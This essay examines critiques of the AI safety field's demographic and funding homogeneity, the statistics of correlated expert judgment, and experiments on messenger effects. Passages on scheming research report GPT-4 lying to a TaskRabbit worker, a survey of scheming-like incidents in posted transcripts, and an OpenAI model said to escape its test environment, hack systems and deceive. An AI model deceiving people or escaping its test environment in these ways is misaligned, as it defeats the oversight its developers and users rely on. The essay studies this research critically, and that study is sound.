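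Okolo's evidence is largely about AI as a whole. Widely used tests of AI models rely on American law, history and culture, and African researchers contribute less than 0.05 per cent of publications at AI conferences. Tech Policy Press' *The dangers of imposing Global North approaches to AI governance* cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. Governments and standards bodies wrote many of those documents, so the AI safety community is at most partly responsible for the imbalance.

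Okolo names two harms, exclusion and AI systems that work less well outside the West, but doesn't mention lost credibility. A Māori speaker at an event for the series came closer to the credibility argument (transcript in Brookings, 2025). The speaker said that the AI safety movement had failed because it had become "a form of technological theology", while granting that its goals were important. If the credibility argument is right, we would expect some people to reject the field even though they share its goals, as this speaker did. But this was one speaker, whose grievances included data centres that drain the Pacific's water and power, and who might have objected just as strongly to a more diverse movement with the same priorities.

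Other writers concerned with the same countries think those countries should give more attention to severe future risks. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that although companies in the Global North are building this technology, its effects may be worst in countries with weak state institutions, economies that depend on labour-intensive exports, or recurring armed conflict. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* likewise says the burden is likely to be greatest for states with the fewest resources to absorb shocks. If so, governments in these countries have their own reasons to listen, but they might ignore a warning that matters to them if it seemed to be a concern of rich foreigners. Okolo mentions groups in Kenya's region, South Africa, Colombia and elsewhere that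 could deliver the warning instead.

### The technology right

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, objects to the motives of people who warn about AI, not to the field's lack of women or Africans. Andreessen (2023) calls them "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that supported American Prohibition, the first out of conviction and the second because it was good for business. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Baptists spread a moral panic about AI and the bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen says some bootleggers want regulation that shields them from competitors and others are "paid to be doomers". Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, points out that Andreessen has a financial interest too, since optimism about AI raises the value of AI companies.

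David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made a similar accusation while advising President Trump on AI. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The sum comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, with Coefficient Giving by far the largest, and concludes that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots.

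The map and Coefficient's own figures support the claim that funding is concentrated. Sacks also claims that the money changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the existential risks that the billionaires talk about. If a campaign about extinction had created the public's fears, extinction should be more prominent among them.

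Sacks, like Gebru, credits the field with a great deal of influence, and he wants it to lose an audience he thinks it has already won. The accusation does not come only from the political right. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made comparable allegations about hidden motives and wealthy backers in the same week as Sacks. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt at intimidation. A related charge, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that the regulation these groups promote would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Anthropic answers that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

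### Would one remedy satisfy all of them?

The left and the right both dislike the billionaires who fund AI safety, but for different reasons. Gebru objects that their money draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* raised a similar worry that other concerns were losing out. Sacks thinks the money buys regulation and fear that Americans would not otherwise want. The left mainly wants a say for the people the field leaves out, while the right wants to know who is paying and to stop an ideology it considers hostile to technology from shaping the law.

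If the field hired former content moderators and union organisers and put bias and labour abuses at the top of its agenda, Okolo might welcome that. Andreessen, who also complains about "thought police", would probably see more of the ideology he dislikes, and if Coefficient Giving paid the salaries, Weiss-Blatt could add the new groups to the map. If the field recruited conservative donors and pastors instead, Sacks would find it harder to describe it as a front for EA billionaires, but a moderator in Nairobi would have no more say than before. A reader of Transformer's article argues that a coalition built from left-wing causes would make AI a partisan issue and drive away the populist right, which has its own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction.

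More independent sources of money would partly address both complaints, provided the new donors were not just more technology billionaires, like several already on Weiss-Blatt's list.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Many in AI safety think these criticisms are irrelevant to whether the risks are real. Adelstein says that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it", and the same goes for the race, sex or address of whoever gives the warning. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is the *ad hominem* fallacy.

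Andreessen answers in *Why AI Will Save the World* that he normally wouldn't question people's motives but will do so here because their position is so unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. This argument has some force when listeners can't test a claim for themselves, but it is weaker than it was in 2023. One of Transformer's readers points out that experiments by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, have since demonstrated some of the problems that early safety researchers predicted. By Andreessen's standard, people could also question his own motives, since he is an investor who predicts that AI will save the world.

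Ahmed and colleagues give a better reason to consider who is making the argument. They argue that the community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, so anyone assessing the claims needs to understand the culture that produced them. Whether an AI system could escape human control is a factual question, and its answer doesn't depend on who asks. But the choice to prioritize preventing that over fixing software that wrongly denies people state benefits depends partly on how much weight future generations deserve. A community full of longtermists is likely to put preventing loss of control first, and a legislator may reasonably want to know that other people would disagree. Much of Gebru's and Okolo's criticism is about these priorities, and they could still object to them even if all the field's technical warnings were correct.

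Calling the argument a fallacy also doesn't refute the claim about credibility, which concerns what does persuade people rather than what should. If a senator ignores a sound warning because of who pays the witness, the bill loses a vote even though the senator reasoned badly. Another commenter under the reposted Wired essay wasn't troubled by this, and described EA as in some ways an elite movement that hopes to appeal to smart, careful people, who are the least likely to be swayed by such attacks. The commenter offered no evidence that legislators or voters would be equally hard to sway.

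## Is it reasonable to trust a homogeneous group of experts less?

Few legislators or voters can check claims about AI risk themselves, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is speaking. The chance that the speakers will all make the same mistakes matters most, and their race, sex and age are usually a poor guide to that.

### What a layperson can go on

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, signs of bias, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Track records help less with the gravest warnings about AI, because by the time a layperson could confirm that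 humans had lost control, it would be too late to act on the warning.

Counting the experts on each side is easy but can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as he is, but their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a listener starts out undecided. When the expert says yes, the listener should become 80 per cent confident. If a follower who always repeats the expert also says yes, the listener's confidence should not change. If an equally good, independent expert also says yes, it should rise to about 94 per cent. Suppose instead that the second opinion comes from a colleague who checks the first expert's reasoning, and who agrees nine times in ten when the answer is right and six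 times in ten when it is wrong. The colleague's agreement should raise the listener's confidence to about 86 per cent.

A second person's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. They can meet this condition without having reached the claim independently. Many AI safety researchers came to the subject through the same few writers, but their agreement is still some evidence if they looked hard for mistakes and would probably have noticed any.

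### How much is agreement worth?

The same reasoning extends to large groups. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, and each estimate misses the truth by an error. The errors have the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the group's average error is then

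σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* independent experts it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the group's:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If 100 experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement is equivalent to about two independent opinions (100 / 50.5). An open letter with 1,300 signatories whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 is equivalent to about ten (1,300 / 130.9).

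Adding more experts barely helps. Averaging cancels the errors that experts make separately but not the errors they share, so *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ however large the group is. Doubling the 100 experts to 200 raises their value from 1.98 independent opinions to 1.99. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper bounds "remarkably low".

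Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for experts who state probabilities. Suppose two well-calibrated experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 per cent, and the listener started at 50. By Kahn's formula, the listener should move to about 90 per cent if the experts are independent, and to about 76 per cent if their correlation is 0.95. Even experts who nearly duplicate each other should therefore change the listener's estimate substantially. The formula never gives a group less weight than a single member, so it can justify ignoring how many experts signed a statement, but not dismissing the statement itself.

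The formula holds exactly only if all the experts are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the group has no overall bias. Kahn's version also requires equal calibration and bell-shaped distributions. Real groups rarely meet these conditions. The formula also doesn't account for how people choose their field. Someone who finds the case for catastrophic AI risk unconvincing is unlikely to spend a career on it, so researchers' agreement that the risk is serious partly reflects who joined.

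The correlation must also be between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that ρ is high. To estimate ρ, researchers need questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used such questions to study panels assembled by Delft University of Technology, checking whether each expert's middle estimate fell above or below the truth. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear-safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents. By the formula, the five managers were worth about 2.2 independent opinions, more than the eight nuclear-safety experts, who were worth about 1.6.

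These figures are rough because Kallen and Cooke recorded only the direction of each error, not its size. They could rule out independence in about half of the panels, which they thought was fewer than many people would have expected. But they tended to find dependence in the panels with the most test questions, so they may have missed it in panels with fewer.

### What makes experts wrong together?

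Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between experts' judgments, for AI safety researchers. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models this correlation and finds that it depends heavily on how correlated the experts' information is. Shared reading, training and data are therefore better warning signs of correlated judgment than shared demographics. AI safety has many such signs, including a common forum and a dominant funder.

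Two experts who took the same course and cite the same experiments will probably share some of the same mistakes, even if one is a white man in Berkeley and the other is a Black woman in London. Two white men of the same age may make quite different mistakes if one studies neural networks and the other studies accidents at nuclear plants.

AI models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Still, unanimity was some evidence of accuracy, as the models were right on 91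 per cent of the questions where they all agreed, compared with 72 per cent for their majority vote overall.

Doctors long disputed whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers, until an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria and most researchers dropped the idea. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation and turned out to be right. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use this case to argue that communities whose members share the same methods and assumptions settle on answers too early. A medical profession with equal numbers of men and women could have made the same mistake if everyone had trusted the same study.

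The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes give social diversity a larger role. They argue that science becomes reliable through criticism within a community, and that people seldom question assumptions that everyone around them shares. Oreskes gives the example of a nineteenth-century theory that higher education would damage women's fertility, whose critics included Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women doctors of the time. Goldman also mentions feminist philosophers' concern that a field that leaves out some viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or to see why it matters.

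The fertility theory was about women, so it mattered that nearly all doctors were men. By the same reasoning, who works in AI safety matters more for some of the field's claims than for others. A group of well-paid young graduates could easily misjudge how much harm faulty benefits software does, or how that harm compares with a future catastrophe. Their race or sex seems less likely to affect whether they can tell that a model behaves differently during a test.

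### Scheming and the talking apes

One well-known warning about groupthink in AI safety comes from *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

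The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child. They and other ape researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. The field lost its funding after he published.

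Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretations. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues add that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that already expected very powerful AI soon.

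Summerfield and colleagues worry about similarities in beliefs and social ties, and don't mention race or sex. The problem with the ape research was exposed by an insider, Terrace, who had once hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter. He changed his mind because he kept better records. Summerfield and colleagues want the same kind of improvement in AI safety because, they say, the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

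A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that estimates of how often models misbehave need proper controls. But the researcher argued that controls matter less when the aim is to find failures, since one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always behaves as intended. If others can rerun the test and see the failure themselves, they also have less need to trust whoever found it.

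In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) acknowledge the weaknesses of the experiments and look for evidence outside the laboratory. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, and the count includes misbehaviour that resembled scheming without being covert. The incidents happened in ordinary use, so the objection that a researcher contrived the scenario does not apply. The evidence is still not fully independent, since the researchers work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and chose X partly because people interested in AI safety use it.

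### Replication and outside agreement

Evidence from outside the group is worth far more than another member's agreement. In the example of 100 experts with a correlation of 0.5, a hundred more members would add the equivalent of only about 0.01 independent opinions. One equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full independent opinion, raising the total from about two to about three. The listener gets this benefit only by giving the outsider that much weight, rather than weighting all 101 opinions equally.

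*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes eight principles that would make such checks routine. At least one independent team would try to break each major safety result, and researchers would disclose their funding and any special access to models. If publishing the details would be dangerous, researchers could share them only with vetted replicators.

In a pilot for the proposal, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person did the coding. The count would also miss any checks done after a paper was written. People outside the field's main network are writing a growing number of safety papers, and they could provide some of these checks if they choose to test existing claims.

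### The other side's interests

People who dismiss the risks of AI can also share errors. If a hundred executives and investors with money in AI companies all say the danger is exaggerated, their agreement should count for less than agreement among people with different interests. They all gain from the same conclusion, so their errors may lean in the same direction, and adding more people like them would not correct that.

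Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have been testing more promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask who funded the research. Something similar may happen at AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, the public sees a favourable selection of the company's findings.

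Safety researchers have interests too, because their grants and jobs depend partly on others thinking the risk is serious. Goldman warns that a whole research community may habitually overstate its evidence to attract funding. Listeners are inconsistent if they apply that warning to safety nonprofits but not to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Sound inference or prejudice?

Without prompting, people don't seem to discount agreement that comes from overlapping information. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) found in three studies that people were more confident when their advisers agreed, but that the degree of correlation in the underlying information didn't affect their confidence. If legislators behave the same way, they may give a close-knit group more credit for its agreement than it deserves. A legislator who distrusts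 AI safety because its members are alike may also be reacting to something other than the risk of shared error.

Suppose a senator hears twelve witnesses who all depend on the same funder and cite the same experiments. If she guesses that their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, she is right to count them as roughly two independent opinions. She should still take those two opinions seriously and ask whether anyone unconnected with the witnesses has repeated the experiments.

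It would be prejudice to trust the witnesses less for being young white men if she had no reason to think that young white men make a particular mistake about AI. The prejudice would be even clearer if she then believed an AI company's engineers who were just as young, white and male. If a laboratory with no ties to the field repeated the experiments and got the same results, she would have much less reason to distrust the witnesses. If her distrust didn't change at all, it probably had little to do with errors they might share.

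## Do people believe a message less because of who delivers it?

People often respond differently to the same message when a different speaker delivers it, which is called a messenger effect. Experiments have found large messenger effects when the speakers differ sharply in expertise or trustworthiness. There is also good evidence that people trust all-male groups of lawmakers less, though those experiments did not involve experts. In the few experiments on AI, the message generally mattered more than the speaker.

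### How large are source effects?

In an early experiment at Yale, Hovland and Weiss found that trusted names persuaded students better than distrusted ones. *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) pooled the results of later decades. Among experiments with a statistically significant result, a change of source explained 9 per cent of the variance in people's responses on average, and a change from a non-expert to an expert explained 16 per cent.

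Nine per cent sounds small, but it isn't. Suppose equal numbers of people hear a message from two different sources, and the average responses of the two groups differ by *d* standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual responses spread). The share of the variance that the source explains is then

*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

If the source explains 9 per cent of the variance in opinions, *d* is about 0.63. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the more persuasive source is more convinced than 74 per cent of those who heard the other. The remaining 91 per cent reflects differences among the listeners and errors in measuring their opinions. It does not measure the power of the message, since both groups heard the same one.

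The true average is probably lower, because Wilson and Sherrell's figure leaves out experiments that found no significant effect. With 50 people in each group, a result is significant by the usual standard only if the source explains at least 3.9 per cent of the variance. If the true figure were 1 per cent, every experiment of that size included in the average would still have found at least 3.9 per cent.

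These figures also measure only the gap between trusted and distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that they had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell how much the trusted names had helped and how much the distrusted names had hurt. Most voters have never heard of any AI safety researcher, so the neutral case would matter most for the field.

The students' own opinions mattered about as much as the source. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7 per cent thought its conclusion justified when it was attributed to a trusted source, and 51.2 per cent when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Among those who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0 and 36.7 per cent. A senator who already doubts that AI is dangerous may find a witness unconvincing mostly because of that doubt.

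### How long does the difference last?

The trusted sources in the Yale experiment lost their advantage within four weeks. By then, the net share of students who had moved towards an article's position had fallen from 23.0 to 12.3 per cent for trusted sources and risen from 6.6 to 14.0 per cent for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. Psychologists call this delayed rise in the influence of distrusted sources a sleeper effect.

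The rise for distrusted sources may not be reliable. Only 61 students attended all three sessions at Yale, and *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) found no sleeper effect in seven replications with a total of 656 people. It did find that trusted sources became less persuasive over time when people were unprepared to argue back. Either way, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed.

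Hovland and Weiss expected an exception when a speaker is so closely tied to an issue that people think of the speaker whenever the issue comes up. If they were right, a bad image should hurt AI safety more with some audiences than with others. A legislative aide who meets the same few organisations every month is reminded of the source each time, while a voter who reads one article by an unfamiliar researcher may soon forget who wrote it.

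### All-male panels

The experiments closest to the claim about homogeneity concern lawmakers. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes two survey experiments. They had more than 1,800 American participants, according to Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate*. In one experiment, people read an invented news story about an eight-member state legislative committee that was either all male or half female. The committee either raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment.

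People considered the committee's decision to lower the penalties more legitimate if women had taken part in it, but the committee's make-up did not affect their view of a decision to raise them. Whatever the committee decided, people rated the process as fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to accept the outcome when half the members were women. In the other experiment, the committee set penalties for mistreating farm animals. Its make-up again affected trust and perceived fairness, but not what people thought of the decision itself.

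Men and women both preferred the balanced committee, and so did Republicans and Democrats. People seem to have taken the absence of women as a sign that something was wrong with the process. They don't seem to have simply sided with their own sex, since men would then have preferred the all-male committee.

Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2025), in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, ran a larger version with more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies. This time the body was a city council, which always decided to require certain employees to take a training course. When the course was about sexual harassment, people rated the decision 0.30 standard deviations higher and the process 0.85 standard deviations higher if the council had four men and four women than if it had only men. By the formula above, the council's make-up explained roughly 2 per cent of the variance in views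 of the decision and 15 per cent in views of the process.

The larger figure is partly due to the wording of the questions. To draw out explicit views, Clayton and colleagues had one of the three questions about the process tell people to think about the "gender composition of the council" before rating its fairness. The questions about the decision did not mention the council's make-up, so 0.30 is a better guide to what people think when nobody asks them about it, although the story had just told them that the council was all men or half women. The analysis also leaves out more than a fifth of the respondents, who had rushed or could not say what the council had decided, and inattentive people are probably less likely to react to a detail like this.

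The two studies disagree about decisions that favour women. In the American study, women's presence made no difference to how people judged such a decision, but in the 12-country study it raised their opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. The later study had many more respondents, so it may have detected an effect that the earlier one missed. People may also have judged the decisions differently because a training course is a much milder measure than heavier penalties.

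How far these findings apply to AI safety is uncertain. Voters may feel entitled to a legislature that resembles them, because lawmakers decide on their behalf, but they may want an expert witness only to be right. The experiment on farm animals is the nearest parallel, because the subject had no special connection with women. If people judge experts as they judge lawmakers, they would trust an all-male panel of AI researchers somewhat less, but their opinion of its recommendations might hardly change.

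The experiments also compared all-male panels with panels that were half women. The share of women in AI safety is somewhere in between. People might object to a panel with one woman in ten almost as much as to an all-male panel, or most of their objection might disappear. Clayton and colleagues varied only sex, so their results don't show how much credibility AI safety organisations lose by being mostly white, young or based in Berkeley.

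### Do visible efforts at diversity put people off?

In a third version of the 12-country experiment, the story attributed the council's balance to a new rule requiring every party to run equal numbers of men and women. People rated this council slightly lower than a balanced council with no explanation, by 0.08 standard deviations for the decision and 0.11 for the process. The rule therefore reduced the benefit of balance by about a quarter for the decision and an eighth for the process. People still much preferred the council elected under the rule to the all-male one.

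The penalty was smallest in countries where quotas already reserve a large share of candidacies for women. The United States has no such quotas, so Americans may react more strongly than average. Clayton and colleagues finished collecting their data in January 2024, a year before President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes. The earlier study, in which Republicans preferred balanced committees, is older still. If an AI safety organisation publicised a diversity drive today, conservatives might react worse than these results suggest, especially if the announcement used language they associate with the left.

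The experiments suggest that conservatives object much less to a diverse group than to some of the methods used to create one. A group can recruit more widely without making its recruitment policy part of its message.

### Typical activists

People can also dislike activists while agreeing with their cause. In a series of studies reported in 2013, Bashir and colleagues found that people tended to see feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. This made participants less willing to associate with a "typical" activist and, in turn, less willing to adopt the behaviour the activist recommended.

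The stereotype in those studies was about how activists behave, not about their race or sex. The equivalent for AI safety would be the "doomer", who is certain of disaster and talks in jargon. People of any age or sex could fit that description, so hiring a more diverse staff would not necessarily remove the stereotype.

*AI X-risk in the News*, a set of surveys, asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction before and after they saw a news item about AI. The average estimate rose most, by 11 percentage points, after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic figures, even though he probably fits the stereotype as well as anyone. It rose by about 9 points after items from CNN and CNBC, and by about 4 after another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy.

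*AI X-risk in the News* interprets the results as evidence that reputable outlets persuade people more. But the content or the author probably mattered more than the outlet's reputation, because the differences within an outlet were as large as those between outlets. Time published both the most persuasive item and one of the two least persuasive, and a Fox News video moved people about twice as much as a Fox News article. The result for Yudkowsky is weak evidence about stereotypes, because his article was also the most alarming. People who answer the same question just before and after reading an alarming article may also guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

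### Party, and speaking against interest

Benegal and Scruggs (2018) gave Americans information correcting false beliefs about the scientific consensus on climate change, and varied who it came from. Republican politicians who spoke up for the consensus were the most persuasive, although the size of the effect depended on the listener's party.

A Republican politician who says something most of the party would rather not hear has two advantages with Republican listeners. The politician shares their party and has no obvious motive for saying it. With Democratic listeners, the politician has only the second advantage. Comparing the two audiences is therefore one way to separate the effect of shared identity from that of apparent honesty, although the audiences also differ in how much they already believed the message.

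Party endorsements can also reduce support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments that randomly varied only the parties' positions on an imaginary American free trade agreement. People supported the agreement significantly less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it.

This may affect AI less than climate change or trade, at least for now. According to the Pew Research Center, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI. But if voters came to see AI safety as a cause of the left, the reaction that Ma and Miles measured could reduce Republican support for it. This gives the field a practical reason to care about its lack of political diversity.

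### Experiments on AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) compared the effect of the messenger with the effect of the message. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Four groups read a short text saying that AI was either good or bad for the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

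| Message | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a news outlet delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average rating by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most 2. The messenger significantly affected only one outcome, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With more than a dozen outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating that compared four kinds of messenger and also found that only the message mattered.

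The experiment would almost certainly have detected a messenger effect as large as the 0.30 for all-male councils. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 860 people read a text from each type of messenger, enough to detect a difference of around 0.14 standard deviations.

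But the two messengers were fairly similar. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers could trust the science behind both versions, and neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer. The result doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a safety researcher funded by a billionaire, an AI company's lobbyist and a priest.

People also changed their beliefs much more than their views on policy. The negative message lowered the rating of AI's environmental effects by 29.4 points, but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. If a large change in belief changes support for regulation so little, a modest loss of credibility may have very little effect on that support.

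*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, covers messages closer to the warnings that AI safety is known for. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first version of the catastrophe message gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

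An executive who says his own product could be catastrophic seems to be speaking against his interest, much like the Republicans who accept climate science. Conservatives may have thought the executives stood to gain from the warning, such as by attracting investment or keeping out competitors, or they may simply distrust technology executives. Engagious does not distinguish between these explanations.

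The second version replaced the executives with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as fearmongering. But the new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people stupid. The company gives no scores or participant numbers, so its report is useful only as a lead.

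In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". So the conservatives who were unmoved by the executives' warnings could still support much of what AI safety organisations want. Their support for the field's proposals depended only weakly on whether they believed the field.

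In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations about AI without saying whose they were. Sixty per cent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 32 per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Because most voters agreed with the Pope's statement without seeing his name, a campaign that credited its appeal to his office would need evidence that his name increased agreement. Toscano and Stone could have measured this by showing the name to a random half of the voters.

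*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The theme mattered more than how a message presented it, for instance as a warning or as a view that many people share. This method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked might persuade some people.

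The ranking makes it harder to infer a messenger effect from public reactions to AI safety. If voters are unmoved when a young man from Berkeley talks about extinction, the reason may be the subject rather than the speaker. A grandmother from Ohio might do no better with the same speech, and the young man might do well if he talked about jobs.

### What the experiments leave out

Hovland and Weiss warned that their students were a captive audience, and the same is true of everyone in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read and whom to invite. If a pastor never asks an AI safety researcher to speak, the congregation will not hear the argument. An experiment that shows everybody the same text doesn't measure this lost exposure, so it could understate the value of a wider range of speakers.

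Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of who delivers a message, because a story a few sentences long that mentions an all-male council makes the council's sex unusually noticeable. In a real debate over an AI bill, people hear from both sides for months, learn where their party stands and see news of incidents, so the make-up of one side's panel is a small part of what they know. Opponents can make it a larger part by drawing attention to it, as David Sacks did with the field's donors, but none of these experiments included an opponent who attacked the messenger.

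The participants were mostly members of the public. Legislators and their staff know more about the subject, and they have to consider voters, party leaders and donors. They may also have a professional habit of asking who pays a witness.

None of these experiments varied the race, sex or age of a person warning about AI, or told people that a group of such experts were alike. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a statement on AI risk signed by six equally qualified scientists. A random half would see six young white men, and the other half would see a mixed group. Within each half, some would learn that one foundation pays all six scientists, and others that the six have separate funders. This would show whether similar demographics or shared funding affects how much people believe the statement, which matters more, and whether shared funding does more harm when the scientists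 also look alike.

The test would need about 180 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each to detect an effect of 0.10. In *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself. That is only about 106 people per source, so a comparison of any two sources would probably miss a difference much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

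### Which traits matter most?

Of the traits that make a messenger persuasive, expertise has the best evidence, with the largest average effect in Wilson and Sherrell's review. AI safety researchers are least vulnerable on this trait because so many have advanced degrees in technical subjects. But the experiments compared experts with non-experts, so they don't show that adding a third person with a doctorate to a panel would make it much more persuasive.

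Apparent motive and political identity probably matter next most. Both can change how people respond to identical information, and the results on climate change suggest that a speaker with the right combination of the two can be especially persuasive. AI safety is more vulnerable on these points because it depends heavily on one funder and has very few conservatives. Listeners may discount even an expert's testimony if they suspect the expert is serving a donor or a party.

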